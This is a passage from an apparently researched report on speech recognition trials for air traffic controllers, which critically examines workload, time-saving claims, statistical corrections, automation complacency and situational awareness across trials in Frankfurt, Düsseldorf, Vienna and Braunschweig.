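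The controllers' figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues observed that controllers skipped some corrections. A controller could leave a wrong entry alone with little consequence, since the simulation pilot still knew the spoken instruction. The simulation pilots had to correct mistakes or the aircraft would do the wrong thing, so their figure is a better guide to how much correction the software needed. But their figure also includes clicking on aircraft to get information before calling the controller.

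The next table gives the controllers' average scores for workload (NASA-TLX), situational awareness (SASHA) and a colour-naming test like the one in the Vienna trial. A higher colour-naming score suggests the controller had more attention to spare.

| Measure | Without recognition | With recognition |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, 0 to 20 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| SASHA, 0 to 6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Colour-naming tasks solved, centre | 32.8 | 51.1 |
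| Colour-naming tasks solved, west | 89.5 | 113.6 |
| Colour-naming tasks solved, east | 56.5 | 53.0 |

The fall in workload was statistically significant. Physical demand fell the most, from 9.2 to 5.6, while mental demand fell from 12.3 to 10.8. The researchers left out the questionnaire's item on the controllers' own performance because some controllers seemed to have misread its scale. With that item included, the averages in the conference paper were 9.7 and 7.5, the same difference as without it.

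The colour-naming results are less certain. The conference paper reports significant improvements for the centre and west positions, but the 2023 article describes them as just short of the usual threshold for significance. Results at the east position varied too much to support a conclusion.

On a trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, the controllers averaged 4.6 and the simulation pilots 4.5. The controllers rated usefulness highest, at 5.1, and robustness lowest, at 4.2. They may not have been able to separate their trust in speech recognition from their trust in the rest of the system, which some users did not know well.

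These scores do not show how much the undo button or the highlighting contributed. They also combine runs in which recognition steered the aircraft with runs in which it did not, so they cannot show whether errors were more disruptive when the aircraft carried them out.

### Why the system acted without asking

The researchers originally planned to make the controller approve any recognised command that could affect safety. To find these commands, a team of experts listed ways the software could fail. They rated each failure on three ten-step scales: how serious its effects would be, how likely it was, and how likely someone was to detect it in time. These ratings gave each failure a risk number.

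No risk number was high enough to require the controller's approval, so the researchers let the system carry out every command that passed the plausibility checks. The result surprised them, and their explanation is that apron controllers do not control the runways, where aircraft move faster and mistakes can have worse effects. The trial system also had no automatic alarms, so a wrong entry could not set off a false alarm.

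Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about entries in radar labels, partly for the opposite reason. They relied on existing warning tools to catch errors that the controller had missed. These tools can catch such errors, but a wrong entry can also set off an alarm when the aircraft is where it should be, so a safety assessment has to count both the errors caught and the false alarms.

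The lack of alarms limits what the Frankfurt result can show about future systems, because one purpose of entering taxi routes is to let the system warn when an aircraft leaves its route. For example, if controllers gave 100 taxi routes, 13 would be wrong or missing at the error and miss rates for route commands in the trial recordings. If the controllers corrected half and each remaining error set off an alarm, there would be six or seven false alarms. Controllers who get many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues themselves expect a different result for a system that has alarms or covers runways.

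### Four ways the automation could reduce safety

The team also considered the general risks of automation, such as frequent errors taking up too much of the controllers' attention. In early simulations, when the software made more mistakes, one participant said that having to check the result of every call left less freedom in timing. Such comments stopped as the error rate fell.

Controllers could also lose track of the situation if they could not see what the system had done. The developers tried to prevent this with the highlighting and the symbols on the map. One participant said that it was always possible to see whether there were errors, but controllers cannot report errors they have overlooked.

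The undo button and manual entry addressed a further risk, that controllers might be unable to override the system. Manual inputs fell sharply, but partly because controllers left some mistakes uncorrected, so the fall doesn't show that these corrections worked well.

The last risk was overconfidence, where people stop checking because the system is usually right. The team considered what could happen if nobody corrected an error and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The trust questionnaire does not show whether people were overconfident, since a high score can mean justified trust or too much of it. Comparing the entries left on the map with the spoken commands, as researchers did for the Vienna labels, would have been a better test, but the team does not report such a comparison.

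In trials by Helmke and colleagues in March 2024, a wrong recording setting cut the recognition rate to about 50%, and the simulation pilots knew they could not rely on the software. Even so, 9% of the commands were still wrong or missing after they had had time to correct them, compared with 4% in April, when recognition worked better. Helmke and colleagues infer that too much trust in the software did not cause the remaining errors. The evidence for this is weak, because the simulation pilots also had many more errors to correct in March.

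### "A pilot would not do that"

In the Frankfurt runs where speech recognition steered the aircraft, the simulator carried out misrecognised commands as well as correct ones. If the software recognised the wrong taxiway, the aircraft could set off along it before the simulation pilot intervened. One participant pointed out that a real pilot would not do that and that the resulting situations would be less critical in real life. Another thought that the worst consequence of a recognition error would be a false alarm.

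The first remark is right about how aircraft move, because a real crew follows the spoken instruction. So the runs with automatic steering probably made recognition errors look more dangerous than they would be on a real apron.

The remark does not cover the effects inside the control room. A false handover would still move the flight to another working position, and a false route could still mislead a colleague who relied on the map. Some surface guidance systems can operate stop bars, which are rows of red lights across a taxiway where crews must stop. If a recognised command could switch these lights, an error could reach the crew without anyone saying it on the radio. The Frankfurt trial did not test this.

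DLR has since licensed its speech understanding software to EML Speech Technology, a Heidelberg company. SESAR JU names Frankfurt's apron controllers as the first planned users. The Swiss air navigation service Skyguide tested the software's technical interfaces in August 2025 (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2025, *DLR–Skyguide Cooperation Analysis of Data Recordings from August 2025*). Before such software feeds a system that raises alarms or controls stop bars, the developers would have to repeat the failure analysis with those functions included.

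## Does recognition still save work once corrections are counted?

Apron controllers in Frankfurt made 15% as many manual inputs with speech recognition as without it. That count doesn't include mental work. Controllers no longer have to pick most values from a menu, but they have to compare each new entry with the instruction they just gave and fix any errors. When no entry appears, they have to decide whether to wait or make it by hand.

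Kleinert and colleagues found that this extra work took up too much of the controllers' capacity in the 2019 simulations. Trials with more accurate software give a better idea of how much work recognition can save. In these trials, researchers timed the manual entries, gave controllers a second task to measure their spare attention, and asked them how hard they had worked. The results do not always agree.

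### Less clicking and shorter flights at Düsseldorf

In the Düsseldorf trial of late 2015, each of the eight controllers handled the complete approach for an hour, with about 35 arrivals, and the final part of the approach for 45 minutes, with aircraft arriving at a rate of 60 an hour, which is above the legal limit for a single runway. They did each exercise twice, once with the mouse alone and once with speech recognition, using the mouse to correct its mistakes.

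The controllers spent about 30% of their time entering and confirming values with the mouse alone, and about 10% with speech recognition. *Reducing Controller Workload with Automatic Speech Recognition* (Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2016) describes this as cutting the workload of maintaining labels by a factor of three. A year later, Helmke and colleagues wrote that recognition cut the controllers' workload by a factor of three, without limiting the claim to label maintenance. The timings support only the 2016 claim about maintaining labels.

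The controllers also sorted a pack of 48 cards whenever traffic allowed and named the cards the researchers had removed. They did this about twice as fast with speech recognition, and their NASA-TLX workload ratings improved by 20%.

The best-known result of the trial is a saving of about 60 litres of fuel per flight. The researchers estimated this from flight times rather than measuring fuel. They calculated how much longer each flight took than if it had landed at its earliest possible time, and found that in the complete approach this extra time was 77 seconds shorter with speech recognition. An Airbus A320 in level flight burns about 2,700 litres an hour, so 77 seconds comes to 57 litres. The table shows the average extra time for each controller.

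| Controller | Mouse only | With recognition | Which run came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 s | 122 s | Recognition |
| B | 164 s | 111 s | Recognition |
| C | 215 s | 188 s | Mouse |
| D | 151 s | 148 s | Mouse |
| E | 272 s | 305 s | Recognition |
| F | 529 s | 209 s | Mouse |
| G | 345 s | 142 s | Mouse |
| H | 156 s | 178 s | Recognition |

Controllers F and G account for 84% of the total saving. Without them the average saving is 16 seconds, or about 12 litres, and flights took longer with recognition for two of the other six controllers. F and G were also the only two who left about a quarter of their commands out of the labels when they had only the mouse. Manual entry may have overloaded them, which would mean that speech recognition helps some controllers a great deal and others hardly at all. But both did their mouse run first, so practice may again explain some of the difference.

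The difference in flight time was statistically significant, but only just. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if recognition had no effect, was 4.9%, and the usual threshold is 5%. In the final approach, flights were only 18 seconds shorter, which could easily be chance, but landings rose from 42.8 to 44.9 an hour, with a p-value of 3.8%.

Helmke and colleagues estimate that an airport with 500 arrivals a day would save 10.5 million litres of fuel a year. This assumes that every arrival, day and night, would benefit as much as those in a busy hour that included a runway closure and an emergency. Eight controllers, two of whom account for most of the effect, are too few to support the estimate.

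### What the clicking time in Vienna leaves out

In their first paper on the Vienna trial of 2022, Helmke and colleagues reported that speech recognition cut the time controllers spent on manual entries from 12,800 seconds to 405, each over 14 hours of simulation. In a later paper, they gave 12,700 seconds and roughly 400, a reduction by a factor of 31. Manual entry therefore took up a quarter of the controllers' time without speech recognition and less than 1% with it.

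The later paper defines clicking time as the time between opening a menu and clicking a value in it. This leaves out the time controllers spend reading a purple value, waiting for one to appear or pressing the accept or reject button. It also leaves out some work in the baseline runs, such as moving the mouse to the label before the menu opens. But checking is the main work that speech recognition adds, and most of it isn't counted because it involves no menu.

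The saving of about 12,400 seconds across the 6,384 commands in the supported runs comes to 1.9 seconds per command. Nobody measured how long controllers spent checking the entries. If the checks had added 1.9 seconds per command, speech recognition would have saved no time. If they had added one second, the total would have dropped from 12,800 seconds to about 6,800, a reduction of a little under half. Checking does not always take extra time, since a controller can glance at a label while listening to the crew's readback.

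Automatic acceptance also made the factor larger, because a controller who found all the values correct did not have to click. If each command had needed a half-second confirming click, and that time had been counted, the supported runs would have taken about 3,600 seconds and the factor would have been about 3.5.

That is close to the factor of three at Düsseldorf, where the researchers did count the time for confirming values. Vienna's factor was ten times larger, even though its software got more commands wrong (2.4%, compared with fewer than 2% at Düsseldorf). The two trials used different displays, but much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers timed.

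The controllers also saved time by leaving some errors uncorrected. They made 5,367 clicks that entered a value in the baseline runs and 126 in the supported runs, which works out to an average of about 2.4 seconds per entry without speech recognition and 3.2 seconds with it. Corrections may take longer than ordinary entries, or they may have involved the slower menus more often. By the researchers' revised count, 445 errors remained in the baseline labels and 198 in the supported ones. If the controllers had fixed all of them at these speeds, speech recognition would have reduced entry time by a factor of about 13 instead of 31.

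### Naming colours between instructions

The colour-naming test is a fairer measure, because controllers cannot do it while they are checking a label. A touchscreen might show the word "red" in green letters, and the controller had to choose the colour of the letters. Controllers could start each item whenever the traffic allowed.

In heavy traffic (42 arrivals an hour), the average number of correct answers rose from 19.9 without speech recognition to 34.2 with it. In medium traffic (30 arrivals an hour), it rose from 34.3 to 47.8. Both increases were statistically significant, with p-values of 2.3% and 3.6%. The controllers thus had about as much attention to spare in heavy traffic with recognition as they had in medium traffic without it.

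This is the strongest evidence from Vienna that speech recognition saves work overall, but controllers can also score higher on the test by checking less. They corrected only about half of the software's failures, so they may have gained some of their extra answers by not looking at the labels. Baseline runs also ended with many errors, but in those runs the controllers could not save time by trusting an entry they had not made themselves. To rule out an effect of less checking, researchers would have to record where the controllers looked, or compare the scores of those who left few errors with those who left many.

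The result also depends on the requirement to enter every command, which the controllers named as one cause of high workload. In Vienna, controllers currently skip some entries, so the gain in spare attention over current practice would probably be smaller.

### What the controllers said about their workload

The controllers rated their workload on four scales. NASA-TLX covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the controller's own performance. The Bedford scale covers average and peak workload. AIM has 15 questions on how the system affects mental workload. For ISA, or instantaneous self-assessment, controllers heard a sound in the headset every five minutes and rated their workload over the last five from 1 (underused) to 5 (excessively busy).

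The table shows how the average ratings changed with speech recognition, after a correction for practice. Negative numbers mean a lower workload, and the p-values are in brackets.

| Scale | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, 1 to 10 | −0.37 (9.2%) | −0.44 (13.0%) | −0.41 (4.4%) |
| Bedford average, 1 to 10 | −0.49 (6.1%) | −0.33 (16.7%) | −0.41 (3.8%) |
| Bedford peak, 1 to 10 | −0.44 (4.6%) | −0.17 (34.3%) | −0.31 (10.4%) |
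| AIM, 1 to 7 | +0.19 (27%) | −0.38 (2.5%) | −0.10 (30%) |
| ISA, 1 to 5 | −0.03 (42.6%) | −0.39 (1.1%) | −0.21 (3.1%) |

Most of the changes favour speech recognition, but they are small. A fall of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale is hard to reconcile with a factor of 31. On NASA-TLX, the clearest improvements were in effort (0.84 points) and physical demand (0.81 points). Mental demand fell by 0.42 points, which was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if recognition mainly replaces manual entry with checking.

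The exception is AIM, on which controllers in medium traffic reported slightly more mental workload with speech recognition than without it. The rise was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Answers to three of the 15 questions were significantly worse with speech recognition before the correction for practice, but none were after it. If the rise is real, it is probably because controllers in medium traffic have time to make their entries by hand, so they gain less from recognition but still have to check it.

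In medium traffic the controllers also tended to rate their own performance lower with recognition (p-value 7.6%), although their labels contained fewer errors. Perhaps they noticed the software's mistakes more than the entries they had forgotten. When asked what had caused high workload, the controllers mentioned wrong entries, especially those in the wrong aircraft's label, and the crowded radio frequency, which affected runs both with and without recognition.

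Controllers' self-ratings can also understate their workload. The Vienna researchers note that controllers usually do not give the highest ISA rating even when extremely busy, which is one reason the researchers added the colour-naming test.

### How far to trust the correction for practice

Several of these results depend on the correction for practice. The paper, which Helmke and Ohneiser reprint, explains this correction using the answers to one NASA-TLX question, in which controllers rated from 1 to 10 how hard they had to work in medium traffic.

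Seven controllers did their supported run first and five did their baseline run first. On average, both groups found their second run easier. The average answer was 5.50 for first runs and 3.42 for second runs, a difference of 2.08. The average difference between supported and baseline runs was 0.58, so practice mattered more than speech recognition.

The researchers removed the effect of practice in three steps:

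1. They halved the difference between first and second runs, which gave 1.04.
2. They subtracted 1.04 from every answer about a first run and added 1.04 to every answer about a second run.
3. They calculated the difference between the supported and baseline runs again for each controller.

The average benefit of speech recognition grew from 0.58 to 0.93 points. More importantly, the controllers' results became more alike. The standard deviation of their differences, a measure of how much they vary, fell from 2.6 to 1.37. The test statistic is the average difference multiplied by the square root of the number of controllers and divided by the standard deviation:

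−0.93 × √12 / 1.37 ≈ −2.35.

The two-sided p-value, which counts large differences in either direction, fell from 45.3% to 3.8%. The paper's table of results gives one-sided p-values, which are half as large (22.6% and 1.9%) because they count only differences in favour of recognition. The p-values in the table of self-ratings above are also one-sided, which makes them look stronger than the usual two-sided figures.

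Correcting for order makes sense when people do two runs in different orders. But the method treats the 2.08 points as exact, although they come from the same twelve people and could have been somewhat higher or lower. A standard analysis that compares the seven controllers with the five and allows for this uncertainty gives a two-sided p-value of 5.3% for the same answers. The benefit is about the same size, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

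The correction also assumes that practice helped both groups equally. The controllers who started with speech recognition rated their second run 1.3 points easier, and those who started without it rated theirs 3.2 points easier. The correction attributes this difference to recognition. But the five who started without it could also have been faster learners, or working by hand first could have prepared them better for the second run. The groups are too small to tell which explanation is right.

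For the ISA ratings, the paper's text reports that the correction improved the p-value for both traffic levels together to 0.3%, but its table shows the p-value getting worse, from 0.3% to 3.1%. The study also tested dozens of separate questions at each traffic level, so a few p-values would probably fall below 5% by chance.

A result is therefore more convincing if it was significant before the correction. The colour-naming result was, with an uncorrected p-value of 1.3% for both traffic levels together. The overall NASA-TLX result became significant only after the correction, which lowered its p-value from 15.6% to 4.4%.

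### Three airports, one controller and an electronic pen

The least favourable workload results come from the Braunschweig tower trial of February and March 2022. Helmke and Ohneiser reprint the detailed results. Five Lithuanian and five Austrian controllers each looked after three simulated airports at once, watching them on rows of monitors. Each controller did two one-hour runs, one with speech recognition and one without, and each run had 23 flights and three ground vehicles. Half the controllers started with speech recognition.

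The controllers tracked flights on a touch display with a column of electronic flight strips for each airport. Each strip had icons for the steps of a flight, such as start-up, pushback, taxi and line-up. In the baseline runs, when the controllers gave an instruction, they tapped the matching icon with an electronic pen, and it turned light green. If there was a choice of taxiways, they also tapped the name of the one they chose.

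In the supported runs, speech recognition switched on the icons for the commands it recognised. These icons turned dark green, and the callsign on the strip appeared in inverted colours for ten seconds. The controllers could switch off a wrong icon or switch on a missing one with a tap of the pen. If they did nothing for ten seconds, the system accepted the icons and turned them light green.

Correction took few taps, but noticing a mistake could be harder. A strip moved between sections of the display as the flight progressed, and the line-up icon, for example, moved it from the ground section to the runway section. After a false line-up, the controller would probably have had to find the strip in its new place before correcting it.

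The software recognised 82.9% of commands during the supported runs and got 6.6% wrong. It did better with the Lithuanian controllers (88.0%) than with the Austrians (77.7%), from whom the developers had less training data. When the researchers processed all the recordings afterwards, the recognition rate was above 91%, partly because the computer had been overloaded during some runs.

| Measure | Without recognition | With recognition | p-value |
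|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, weighted score | 38.9 | 43.1 | 2% |
| Bedford, average workload | | 0.9 points higher | 0.1% |
| Bedford, peak workload | | 0.7 points higher | 0.1% |
| ISA, 1 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 15% |
| Time to sort cards | 395 s | 364 s | 24% |

The controllers filled in three workload questionnaires after each run. NASA-TLX and Bedford showed significantly more workload with speech recognition, and AIM showed no overall difference. The ratings during the runs and the card-sorting times suggested less workload with speech recognition, but neither difference was significant. Ohneiser and colleagues, who compare this trial with the ones in Norway and Rome, summarise the outcome as a slight reduction in workload at a low level. For the Braunschweig trial, that summary fits the two non-significant differences but leaves out the significant increases on NASA-TLX and Bedford.

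After both runs, the controllers gave an average of 7.8 out of 10 to the statement that speech recognition helped them keep their workload acceptable. This seems inconsistent with their NASA-TLX and Bedford ratings. One explanation is that the final questionnaire asked about the technology in general, and the controllers may have judged its potential. The unfamiliar airports also affected the ratings. Of the 20 answers about causes of high workload, 15 mentioned the airports and four mentioned checking the software's output.

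The NASA-TLX score rose among the Lithuanians and stayed the same among the Austrians, even though the software recognised the Lithuanians' commands better. Poor recognition alone therefore does not explain the increase. The Lithuanians liked the electronic strips even without speech recognition, while the Austrians had to get used to them. Perhaps the Lithuanians could already make their entries so easily that speech recognition helped them little.

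The controllers' comments support this. For those who had tapped the icons while speaking, manual entry took almost no extra time. Two said that a missed command doubled the effort, because they first had to notice it was missing and then enter it with the pen.

### When manual entry is already quick

A simple calculation shows why the same technology can save work in one control room and add it in another. In this invented example, checking a correct entry takes 1 second. A missed command takes 2 seconds longer than an ordinary manual entry, because the controller first waits to see whether anything will appear. A wrong entry takes 6 seconds longer than a manual one. If manual entry takes m seconds, the average time per command with speech recognition is

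(share recognised × 1) + (share missed × (m + 2)) + (share wrong × (m + 6)).

The table gives the result for a menu entry that takes 4 seconds and a pen tap that takes 1.5 seconds. The last row uses the lowest recognition rate from the 2019 simulations, with an error rate of 5%.

| | Menu entry | Pen tap |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry by hand | 4.0 s | 1.5 s |
| With recognition, Vienna rates | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
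| With recognition, remote tower rates | 2.1 s | 1.7 s |
| With recognition, lowest 2019 rate | 4.7 s | 2.9 s |

At the remote tower's rates, speech recognition would halve the work of a controller who uses menus and slightly increase the work of one who uses a pen. Even the more accurate software from Vienna would save the pen user only 0.2 seconds per command. The real times are unknown, and a controller who skips the checks will save more time. But an air navigation service considering speech recognition should time its current entry method before it looks at recognition rates.

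Better software can reduce the remaining work only so much if controllers still check every entry. In the example with menus and Vienna's rates, the controller spends 0.9 of the 1.5 seconds checking correct entries. If the software never made a mistake, the average would still be 1 second.

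## Do controllers keep track of the traffic when the machine makes the entries?

Entering a command by hand takes time, but it may also help the controller remember the instruction. If it does, speech recognition could weaken the controller's situational awareness, which means knowing where the traffic is, what instructions each crew has and what will happen next. Controllers need this awareness even when every label is correct, because they still have to decide which aircraft should turn first.

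### Does making an entry help a controller remember it?

People remember what they have produced or done themselves better than what they have only read or watched. In the late 1980s V. D. Hopkin, a British specialist in human factors, applied this finding to paper flight strips. Controllers wrote their instructions on an aircraft's strip and sometimes pushed the strip out of line as a reminder. Hopkin argued that controllers remembered what such a reminder meant because they had made it themselves, and that automation could take this benefit away.

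Making an entry by hand also makes the controller check the aircraft's label. To change an assigned level from 240 to 200 in a menu, the controller has to find the aircraft, open the right cell and choose the new level. When software enters the 200, the controller can move on without looking at the label.

*How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996) presents both Hopkin's argument and the case against it. The case against is that keeping records takes attention away from the radar screen, so controllers without this task could spend more time watching the aircraft. Controllers report informally that they put record-keeping second when traffic is heavy.

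With speech recognition, the controller still decides on each command, says it aloud and listens to the readback. Hopkin's argument therefore applies here only if writing or clicking adds to the memory that deciding and speaking have already formed. US researchers tested this in the 1990s, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to replace paper strips with electronic ones.

### Strips that controllers could not touch

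Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, tested 20 instructors at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, all fully qualified en-route controllers with an average of 6.7 years' experience. Ten worked with normal strips, which they could move and write on. The other ten had strips that showed only four of the usual 31 items: the callsign, aircraft type, assigned altitude and route. The researchers had glued the strip holders together, and these controllers could not touch or mark the strips.

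Each controller worked two simulated exercises of about half an hour. In the second, the researchers stopped the traffic after 16 minutes and had the controllers turn away from the radar. The controllers marked the aircraft they remembered on a blank map and filled in missing details on a set of strips. They then turned back to the screen and drew the path they expected each flight to take over the next ten minutes.

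| Measure | Normal strips | Restricted strips |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft placed on the map | 63% | 75% |
| Aircraft placed with the right callsign | 30% | 44% |
| Altitudes on entering the sector recalled, for flights on the screen | 23% | 25% |
| Later turns that the controller had planned | 52% | 80% |

Only the difference in planned turns was statistically significant. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of memory, but the controllers who wrote nothing did better on average on all four measures.

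The researchers also tested whether controllers remembered to do things later. Three times during the exercise, a pilot asked for something, such as a lower altitude, before the aircraft had entered the controller's airspace. The controller had to tell the pilot to wait and then return to the request without a prompt. Those with restricted strips granted significantly more of these requests, although they could not mark or move a strip as a reminder. Vortac and colleagues suggest that a lower workload may have left them more time to find the information in other ways.

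One result favours the normal strips. At the end of the first exercise, controllers with restricted strips had on average 1.1 more route changes still to make than those with normal strips. In the second exercise, controllers with normal strips turned 13 of the 20 aircraft that they had not planned to turn, while those with restricted strips turned 4 of 17. The controllers with normal strips may have noticed sooner that a route needed correcting. However, the restricted strips also left out most of the flight information, so the experiment cannot show whether writing made the difference.

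### Atlanta controllers with no strips at all

Albright and colleagues tested controllers with no strips at all. Twenty controllers from the Atlanta en-route centre each worked two 25-minute simulations of a busy high-altitude sector they knew, one with strips and one with a notepad instead. Without strips, they could still call up an aircraft's flight plan on a small computer display.

| Measure | With strips | Without strips |
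|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching the radar | 14.2 min | 19.0 min |
| Flight plans called up | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Time to grant a pilot's request | 24.0 s | 34.9 s |

All three differences were significant. An expert observer's ratings of the controllers' work did not differ significantly, and neither did the controllers' ratings of their own workload. Four of the controllers wrote nothing on the notepad.

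The extra radar time supports the argument for automation. Controllers who no longer had to keep records spent a third more time watching the traffic, even though they had to request information that used to be in front of them. They probably answered pilots more slowly because of those requests. Speech recognition would avoid this delay, because the label still displays the assigned values.

Neither experiment supports the fear that controllers lose track of traffic as soon as they stop recording their instructions. But all the controllers had learned to control traffic with strips, and they worked without strips for less than an hour. A controller who trained with automatic entry might develop different habits. Neither experiment included software that wrote wrong values on the strips, so they could not test whether controllers check machine-made entries.

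### Why people check a reliable system less

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system too little because it is usually right. It is most likely when people have other tasks to attend to, and it also affects experienced people. Skipping a check can also be sensible when errors are rare. In the Vienna trial of 2022, about one displayed entry in forty was wrong. If a check takes one second, a controller who checks every entry spends about 40 seconds for each error found, compared with seven seconds when one entry in seven is wrong.

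Controllers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if they look at the entry. A controller who glances at a value sometimes misjudges whether it is right, because they have misread a digit or misremembered the instruction. If nearly all entries are right, most apparent errors are false alarms, and the controller learns to ignore weaker suspicions.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each glance produces an impression of wrongness, x, which varies from glance to glance with a standard deviation of 1. It averages 0 for correct entries and 3 for wrong ones. If p is the share of entries that are wrong, a controller who wants to make as few misjudgements as possible should object when

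x > 1.5 + ln((1 − p) / p) / 3.

The controller catches a smaller share of the errors when errors are rarer, even though the glances are just as informative. If half of the entries are wrong, the threshold is 1.5 and the controller catches 93% of the errors. If one in seven is wrong, the threshold rises to 2.1 and the controller catches 82%. If one in forty is wrong, the threshold is 2.7 and the controller catches 61%.

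Better software still leaves fewer errors in this example. Of 1,000 entries, about 26 would remain wrong if the software got one in seven wrong, and about 10 if it got one in forty wrong. But the number of remaining errors falls more slowly than the number the software makes.

In the model, if controllers consider a missed error ten times as bad as a needless objection, the threshold at one in forty falls to about 2.0. They then catch 85% of the errors, but they also object to about one correct entry for every wrong one.

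The Vienna controllers corrected only about half of the software's failures and left 3.4% of commands wrong or missing. Complacency, lack of time and the label's hidden fourth line could each explain part of this. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the error rate while keeping the display and traffic the same, and record where the controllers looked. In Frankfurt, researchers considered overconfidence in their failure analysis but did not measure it.

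### Alertness when there is little to do

Complacency is about how people divide their attention, but attention can also fade over time. Ohneiser describes MINIMA, a European project that simulated a future in which approach controllers mainly monitor automated traffic and rarely speak to crews. Fourteen Italian controllers wore sensors that recorded their brains' electrical activity. After 40 minutes, a measure of alertness calculated from these recordings had fallen by almost 50%.

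In a second version, the system responded when the controller's alertness dropped. It returned some automated tasks to the controller, such as taking over arriving flights, or presented questions about the traffic. It also used visual cues to draw attention to aircraft the controller had rarely looked at. With these measures, alertness fell by only 21%.

This suggests that giving people something to do helps keep them alert. The trial combined several measures, so it does not show which of them worked. A change in brain activity also does not necessarily mean that a controller will miss errors. The controllers had much less to do than those in Vienna, who still gave a command about every eight seconds. Loss of alertness is more likely to be a problem in quiet periods, which the trials of label entry did not cover.

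### What the Vienna controllers said about their awareness

After each run, the Vienna controllers answered the SASHA questionnaire on situational awareness, rating six statements on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always". The table shows how much their average answers improved with speech recognition, for both traffic levels together and after the correction for practice. The p-values are one-sided, as in the researchers' other results.

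| Statement about the run | Improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The controller was ahead of the traffic | 0.32 | 1.4% |
| The controller began to focus on a single problem or aircraft | 0.01 | 47.8% |
| There was a risk of forgetting something important, such as an entry | 0.49 | 0.5% |
| The controller could plan and organise the work as wanted | 0.31 | 4.3% |
| An unexpected event surprised the controller | 0.01 | 49.1% |
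| The controller had to search for information | 0.39 | 5.5% |
| All six statements | 0.26 | 1.8% |

Scores improved by about a quarter of a point overall, by 0.17 in medium traffic and 0.33 in heavy traffic. Neither increase was significant separately (p = 8.6% and 5.3%). Before the correction for practice, the p-value for both traffic levels together was 5.4%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The Vienna result is weak, but scores also rose in Madrid and Frankfurt.

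Answers improved most on the statement about the risk of forgetting something, for which the questionnaire's example was entering spoken commands into the labels. Speech recognition takes over this task, so a better answer does not have to mean a better grasp of the traffic. Without that statement, the average improvement is 0.21 points. Answers to the statement about surprises hardly changed. That statement is a more direct measure of awareness, since a controller who has lost track of the traffic should be surprised more often.

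The controllers said they were further ahead of the traffic and better able to plan when the software made the entries, which fits the improved planning in the Oklahoma experiment. These results give no sign that they felt less aware.

### More trust, but not in the accuracy

The controllers also rated their trust in the system on the seven-point scale of the SATI questionnaire. In heavy traffic, trust was 1.12 points higher with speech recognition (p-value 0.2%). In medium traffic, it was 0.48 points higher, which was not significant (p-value 17%). For both levels together, it was 0.82 points higher (p-value 0.5%).

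In the separate answers about trust, the controllers rated the system 1.66 points more useful with speech recognition and were 1.17 points more confident working with it. Their ratings of its reliability and accuracy rose by only about 0.2 points, and neither change was significant. In medium traffic, both ratings were slightly worse with speech recognition than without it.

This is mildly reassuring, because controllers who find a system useful but not especially accurate have a reason to keep checking it. However, the Vienna researchers suggest that controllers in heavy traffic had less time to develop doubts and had to use the system as it was. If they are right, trust rose most when controllers had the least chance to find out whether it was justified.

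As in Frankfurt, the scores alone cannot show whether anyone trusted the software too much. Researchers could check whether the controllers who gave the highest trust ratings also missed the largest share of wrong entries.

### Errors that a questionnaire cannot find

Suppose a controller clears DLH27V to flight level 200, the software enters 220, and the controller does not notice. The controller will then answer questions about the run as if all the labels had been correct. Missing an error can even improve the ratings, because a controller who notices many mistakes is likely to feel less in control.

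People also misjudge things that they could in principle observe. Several of the Atlanta controllers thought they had been less able to watch the radar without strips, but the researcher with the stopwatch had recorded nearly five minutes more radar watching when they worked without them.

To test this directly, researchers could stop the simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask the controller for the latest level assigned to each aircraft. They could then compare each answer with the recording and the label. Suppose the controller cleared DLH27V to flight level 200 but the label shows 220. If the controller answers 200, they still remember the instruction and only the label is wrong. If they answer 220, the false entry has probably replaced the instruction in their memory, which is worse because they may plan other aircraft around it.

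A controller who cannot recall a flight's details may still be working well, because people do not need to memorise a figure that they can look up. In the Oklahoma experiment, controllers recalled only about a quarter of the altitudes at which the flights on their screens had entered the sector, whichever strips they used. Forgetting does make a wrong label more serious, because a controller who does not remember the instruction will rely on the label.

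Asking questions also has drawbacks, because stopping the traffic interrupts the controller's work and people who expect to be asked about levels may start to memorise them. A less disruptive method is to leave the screen visible and measure how long the controller takes to answer. This would show whether the controller knows where to look, but not whether the answer came from memory or from reading the screen.

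### Drawing attention to an unread entry

An eye tracker can detect some missed checks while there is still time to correct the entry. It is an infrared camera, usually below the screen, that measures where a person is looking. Ohneiser, Adamala and Salomea (2021), in *Integrating Eye- and Mouse-Tracking with Assistant Based Speech Recognition*, used one to replace the click that confirms an entry:

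1. The recognised value appears in the label in yellow.
2. If the controller does not look at the label, a white frame appears around it. The frame changes to yellow, light blue and dark blue at five-second intervals.
3. If the controller looks at the label, or rests the mouse on it, the frame turns green. The controller then has ten seconds to correct the value before the system accepts it.
4. If the controller has not looked at the label within 25 seconds, the system discards the value.

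Unlike in Vienna, an entry disappears without becoming valid if the controller never looks at the label, whether the entry is correct or false.

A licensed controller and a former trainee tested the design in May 2021. They guided simulated arrivals to Düsseldorf for up to an hour with the eye tracker, and for the same length of time with a version in which they clicked to confirm each entry. Both versions used speech recognition, so the trial compared two ways of confirming an entry.

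The eye tracker recorded a look at every label that received a spoken entry, on average 123 times per run. The controllers nearly always looked before the frame changed colour, so the trial hardly tested the later warnings. It also did not test how well controllers caught mistakes, because the software removed almost all misrecognised commands before they reached the screen.

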